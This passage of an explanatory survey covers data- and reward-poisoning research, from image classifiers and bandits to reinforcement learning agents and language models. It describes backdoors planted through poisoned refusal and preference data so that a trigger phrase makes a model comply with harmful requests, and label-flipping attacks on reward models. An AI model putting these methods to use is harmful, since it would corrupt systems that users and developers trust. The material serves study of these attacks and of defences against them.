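Other attacks share the difficulty Mei and Zhu's method has with non-convex learners. Lu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that existing attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy worked best on convex models and less well against deep networks, partly because they took too long to compute.

Deep networks can be poisoned, although an earlier team, quoted by Huang, Geiping and colleagues in *MetaPoison* (2020), had called neural networks "more resilient" to poisoning after its attack failed on them. Huang and colleagues agree that the exact bilevel problem is intractable for deep networks, but they found an approximation that works. Barely visible changes to a small share of the training images could make a network misclassify one chosen picture while it performed normally on others. The attack also succeeded against Google's AutoML service, whose inner workings they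 couldn't see.

An attack that is optimal against one neural network can be weak against the network the victim actually trains, because the attacker doesn't know in advance the random initial weights or the random order of the training data. When Huang and colleagues optimized the poison against one network, it worked poorly on others. They got better results by averaging over 24 networks at different stages of training.

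### Language models

Large language models learn from so much text that an attacker can supply only a tiny fraction of it, but this may offer little protection. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, reported that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly the same as the training set grows. The percentage of poisoned data needed would then shrink as models get bigger, so a defender who relies on that percentage to judge how hard an attack is could be badly misled.

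After this initial training, developers usually teach a language model to imitate example answers and then to produce answers that people prefer. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker poisons one or both of these later stages in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker tries to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a certain phrase and then complies with harmful requests.

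When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. Training on clean preference data then brought the success rate close to zero, so the backdoor seemed to be gone. But it could return if some of the preference data were poisoned too. On the smallest model, the results after one common form of preference training were:

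| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference data poisoned | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues describe the last two rows as having the same total budget of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so the number of poisoned examples may differ. With another form of preference training, poisoning either stage alone failed, while poisoning both stages succeeded on the larger models but not on the smallest.

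As with the filters, a test against the wrong attack made the system look safer than it was. Sanderson and colleagues cite Mei and Zhu, but their attacks aren't optimal in Zhu's sense, because they picked the poisoned examples at random and deliberately didn't optimize the trigger phrase. Their results show that some attack works with a certain amount of poisoning, but an optimal attack could need much less. Likewise, when an experiment shows that a certain number of poisoned documents is enough, a smaller number could also be enough.

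Researchers may not yet be able to find the optimal attack on a language model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that the problem is no longer well defined. With an image classifier, researchers could limit how much each pixel changed and count the errors. With language models, "harmful" text has no formal definition, poison can enter at several stages of training, and later stages can overwrite it. Rando and colleagues also write that researchers can't optimize poison for language models, and that a single training run can cost millions of dollars, which rules out most of the comparisons a careful test would need.

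The point about optimization may not hold for long, because Engstrom and colleagues have computed gradients through entire training runs. They used these gradients to poison a model, though it was only an image classifier.

In response to the argument that the field has simply moved from toy problems to real ones, Rando and colleagues accept that showing a real system can be attacked is useful even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. For scientific progress, however, they recommend smaller, exactly defined problems on which researchers can compare attacks and defences. Mei and Zhu's spam filter and lake record are problems of that kind.

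## What the same view implies for the rewards given to learning agents

Zhu and his co-authors have also used small, exactly defined problems to study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the results of its own actions. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The action can also change the next state. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is called its policy, and the agent tries to learn the policy that earns the most reward over time.

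Nobody tells the agent which action is right, so whoever controls the rewards can steer what it learns. In their 2018 overview, Zhu and colleagues treat reward shaping as teaching. A teacher alters the rewards so that the agent quickly learns a target policy, and the best teacher keeps both the learning time and the total alteration small. In his control paper later that year, Zhu treats the same alteration as an attack, which he calls "adversarial reward shaping".

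His example is a multi-armed bandit, an agent that repeatedly chooses from the same few options, each with an average reward that it doesn't know. A news site that tests which articles get the most clicks works this way. The attacker sees each choice and its true reward, and adds some amount u to the reward before the agent receives it. The attacker's cost for the round is:

u² + λ · (1 if the agent didn't choose the target option, 0 if it did)

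The weight λ sets how much each unwanted choice adds to the sum the attacker minimizes. A change of 0.5 adds 0.25, so when λ is 1, the change is worth making if it prevents a single unwanted choice. A friendly teacher could minimize the same sum with a good option as the target. Zhu adds that the attacker's target needn't be the worst option.

### Steering a bandit at little cost

In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018), Jun, Ma and colleagues, including Zhu, proved that such an attack can make the agent choose the target option in all but a vanishing share of T rounds, while the total change to the rewards grows only as log T. The attacker doesn't need to know the options' true average rewards. The result holds for two common algorithms, ε-greedy and UCB. ε-greedy picks the option with the best average so far, apart from occasional random tries, while UCB gives a bonus to options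 it has rarely tried.

The attack requires only small total changes to the rewards because the attacker never alters the target's rewards. When the agent picks another option, the attacker lowers that reward until the option's average falls below the target's, so the agent then prefers the target. An ε-greedy agent that makes a random try in round t with probability 1/t will make about 10 random tries in 10,000 rounds and about 14 in a million. The attacker changes a reward only when one of these tries lands on another option, so a run a hundred times as long requires roughly 50% more total change. Raising the target's rewards instead would require a change in almost every round.

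In a simulation with two options whose average rewards differed by 0.1, the agent chose the worse option in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds when attacked and in 6 without the attack. The agent's efficiency makes it easier to attack, because a good bandit algorithm soon stops choosing options that look bad. An agent that kept trying options at random at a fixed rate would require more tampering from the attacker, but it would also collect less reward when nobody was attacking.

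Jun and colleagues put no limit on the size of a single change, and their attack on UCB makes large changes near the start. They leave open the case of an attacker who is more limited because they can only turn clicks into non-clicks. They also leave open whether an attack could succeed with a smaller total change to the rewards. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) answers that question for another family of bandit algorithms. The total change made by its attack grows no faster than the minimum that any attacker who doesn't know the victim's algorithm must make.

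### How large a change has to be

Many attackers can change a reward only by a limited amount. Suppose an agent has two actions with average rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, and an attacker can shift each average by at most d. The strongest attack lowers the first to 1.0 − d and raises the second to 0.6 + d, so the attacker can make the worse action look better only if d is greater than 0.2.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, extended this reasoning to agents whose actions have later consequences. Their agent uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run value of every action in every state. A reward one step later counts for γ times as much as a reward now. If an attacker adds Δ to every reward, long-run values rise by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ and so on, which adds up to Δ/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues prove that no series of changes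 of at most Δ can push the agent's estimates further than this in the long run. The agent therefore ends up with the best policy, whatever the attacker does, if:

Δ < (1 − γ) × (smallest gap) / 2

The smallest gap is the least difference in long-run value, in any state, between the best action and the next best. They also construct an attack that succeeds if:

Δ > (1 + γ) × (largest gap the attacker must reverse) / 2

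With γ = 0, both formulas give 0.2 for the two-action example. With γ = 0.9 and the same gap of 0.4 in long-run value, one gives 0.02 and the other 0.38, and the theorems don't determine what happens between those two values.

Zhang and colleagues tested the thresholds on a corridor of five positions, where each move gives a reward of -0.1 and reaching the goal at one end gives a reward of 1. The attacker wanted the agent to walk into the wall at the other end. The agent was safe from reward changes below 0.0069, and the theory guaranteed a successful attack above 0.132. Attacks with changes of 0.1 also succeeded, so the upper threshold is higher than it needs to be.

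An attacker who can watch the agent learn can succeed faster. A fixed attack makes the same change to the reward whenever the agent takes a given action in a given state, so the attacker has to wait for the agent to reach the states that matter by chance. In the worst case, the wait grows exponentially with the number of states. An adaptive attacker first rewards the agent for moving to the most distant of the states that matter, trains it to choose the desired action there, and then leads it to the next. If only a few states matter, the time this takes grows polynomially with the total number of states.

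In the corridor, the agent did not have the policy the attacker wanted for about 9,430 of 100,000 steps under a fixed attack, and for about 30 under an adaptive one. But the adaptive attacker could change rewards by up to 1, and the fixed attacker only by up to 0.2. When the limit was 0.1, the adaptive attack did no better than the fixed one.

### Honest mistakes in a reward function

As a defence, Zhang and colleagues recommend rewards that leave large gaps between good and bad actions. Their paper is about attackers, with a paragraph on teachers, but its proof of safety depends only on the size of the changes to the rewards. One can therefore infer that the guarantee also covers a designer's honest mistakes of the same size.

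Suppose a designer sets rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 for two actions and is sure that each is within 0.15 of what it should be. At worst, the correct values are 0.85 and 0.75, so the agent will still learn the right action. If each reward could be wrong by 0.25, the correct values might be 0.75 and 0.85, and the agent might learn the wrong action.

Mistakes are usually less harmful than attacks of the same size, because nobody has optimized them to do harm. Suppose two actions have correct rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, and each written reward is off by a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3. The ranking reverses only about 6% of the time, whereas an attacker with the same limit could always reverse it. But the agent searches for the highest written reward, so with many actions it can find harmful errors that an attacker would otherwise have to create. If there are 100 inferior actions, each correctly worth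 0.6 and each with its own random error, the chance that at least one looks best rises to about 32%. If all errors are smaller than 0.2, the best action still ranks first, however many inferior actions there are.

A worst-case guarantee can also greatly understate how well an agent performs. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that agents trained with its defence did far better under actual attacks than the guaranteed minimum.

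Larger gaps between rewards protect their ranking only against errors that don't grow with the gaps. If the designer multiplies both rewards by ten, an attacker with a fixed limit needs a change ten times as large to reverse the ranking. But the scaling doesn't help a designer who misjudges rewards by up to 30%, because the possible error also grows tenfold.

Real mistakes in reward functions may also be far larger than any threshold of this kind. A designer who rewards a cleaning robot for speed and forgets about breakages has left out the penalty for breaking a vase entirely, rather than setting it wrong by 0.15. Zhang and colleagues also assume a finite list of states and an agent that keeps trying every action in each of them, but a designer can't check the size of an error in a situation that nobody thought to list.

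There may also be no correct reward to measure the error against. A news site can count clicks, but its editors and readers may disagree about what an article is worth. Unless they agree on a number, nobody can say whether the click reward is within 0.2 of it.

### Large changes in a few episodes

In his May 2024 slides, Zhu considers an attacker who can change anything by any amount, but only in a small share of training episodes (an episode is one run of the task from start to finish). In his example, an agent learns to make a simulated cheetah run. The attacker multiplies every reward by −100 in 1% of the episodes, and the cheetah learns to run backward. The unaltered episodes contribute 0.99 times the true reward to the average and the altered ones contribute −1 times, so the average is −0.01 times the true reward and the agent does best by doing the opposite of what its designer wanted.

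Zhu and his co-authors replaced one step of the training method, a linear regression, with a version that resists outliers. The cheetah then ran forward. If a share ε of episodes is corrupt, they guarantee a policy that falls short of the best by at most on the order of ε^(1/4). Halving this bound requires cutting the share of corrupt episodes by a factor of 16.

By the same inference, this method would cover honest errors that are large but rare, such as a sensor that occasionally fails. It wouldn't help with a badly written reward function, which is wrong in the same way in every episode.

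The slides also cover backdoors. A user who can't afford to train an agent for the video game Breakout downloads one from a dubious website. It plays well until a special pattern appears on the screen, and then it stops moving the paddle. The defence first runs the agent where the attacker can't show it the pattern, and records the main ways the screens vary. It then reduces every new screen to those kinds of variation before the agent sees it, which should remove the pattern. The user doesn't have to retrain the agent but needs a safe place to run it first.

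### Best attacks and best defences

An attacker can also interfere with an agent that has finished learning. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, including Zhu, 2023) describes an attacker who can change the true state, what the agent observes, the action it takes, or the reward it receives. The attacker can only make changes from a permitted list, which keeps the attack hard to notice.

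Their main idea is to treat the attacker as a second reinforcement learning agent whose environment includes the victim. The attacker observes what has happened so far in the current step, chooses a permitted change, and earns a reward for harming the victim or for each of the victim's actions that matches a target policy. If the victim's policy is fixed, finding the best attack is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker can compute this attack in polynomial time or learn it by interfering and observing the results.

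Defence is harder. As with the data filters, an attacker can get past a defence built against one known attack. McMahan and colleagues therefore propose that the victim choose the policy that does best against the strongest attack on that policy. This makes the problem a game in which the victim moves first. Finding even an approximate solution is NP-hard if the attacker can change what the victim observes. Otherwise, the victim can efficiently compute the best defence among policies that don't depend on past events.

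Zhu wrote in 2018 that work on adversarial learning mostly left out game theory, and this partly fills that gap. It also gives a true optimum, which the attacks on spam filters and neural networks did not. But "polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, observations, actions and rewards. With 100 states, 100 observations, 4 actions and 10 possible rewards, the attacker has to plan for up to about 400,000 situations, and a video game has vastly more states.

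### Rigging a game between agents

When several agents pursue their own interests, there may be no single best policy to protect. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with equal probability. Zhu's slides show how an attacker can make both players choose rock. The attacker changes the result of paper against rock from a win worth 1 to a loss of 0.01. Against rock, paper now does slightly worse than rock and scissors does much worse, so neither player has a reason to switch.

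*Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) considers "a benevolent game designer or a malevolent adversary", roles that correspond to Zhu's teacher and attacker. Both want the smallest change to the rewards that makes a chosen pair of strategies the only equilibrium. The designer may want to make an unfair game fair, while the adversary may want to favour one player. The equilibrium has to be the only one because the players might otherwise settle on another.

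Wu and colleagues show exactly when rewards can be changed to make a chosen pair of strategies the only equilibrium of a one-round game between two players where one's gain is the other's loss. The two strategies must use the same number of actions, and each player's expected reward must lie strictly between the lowest and highest rewards allowed. The paper also gives an efficient method for finding a change that is nearly as small as possible.

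In a companion paper, *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023), the attacker alters the records from which two agents learn about a game, but not the game itself. The agents then adopt the attacker's target equilibrium, which the real game may not have. To be sure of success, the attacker has to make the target the only equilibrium in every game the agents might infer from the altered records. The attacker needs only a rough idea of how the agents learn to do this. The paper presents the attack as a necessary step towards more robust learning methods, but does not supply a defence.

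Other researchers have taken up this work. *The Game Changer Problem* (2026), on controlling equilibria with discrete rewards, cites several of Zhu's papers on games. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) connects reward design to mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested players to behave as the designer wants. It describes writing a reward function as mechanism design for one agent, so known limits on what rules can achieve also apply to rewards.

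### Flipping preference labels

Preference training for language models often uses rewards from a reward model, which learns to score answers by training on human annotators' choices between pairs of answers. An attacker working as an annotator can change the reward by reporting false preferences.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how few labels such an attacker must flip. Zhu had no part in the study, but the question is similar to those he asks. They give upper and lower bounds on the minimum number of flips needed to reach a chosen reward, and a method for reducing the number of flips in existing attacks. They tested the method on an attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. It reduced the number of flips by 8% to 13%, depending on the model, on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons,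 and by 20% to 30% on one of about 161,000. It gave no reduction on a dataset of fewer than 4,000 comparisons.

The attack that flipped fewer labels was sometimes weaker. On the largest dataset, the original attack made one model's answers 55% longer, while the version with fewer flips made them only 27% longer, so part of the reduction in flips came from weakening the attack. The bounds also assume an idealized setting in which the attacker can adjust the probability of each preference instead of flipping whole labels, and the developer's training finds the best possible reward model.

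Still, as with the spam filter, a defender who treated the 5% attack as the worst case would have overestimated how many flips an attacker needs. Under the same assumptions, the lower bound should also apply to careless annotators. If they make fewer mistakes than the bound, they can't accidentally produce the attacker's chosen reward, though they might produce a different bad reward that takes fewer flips.
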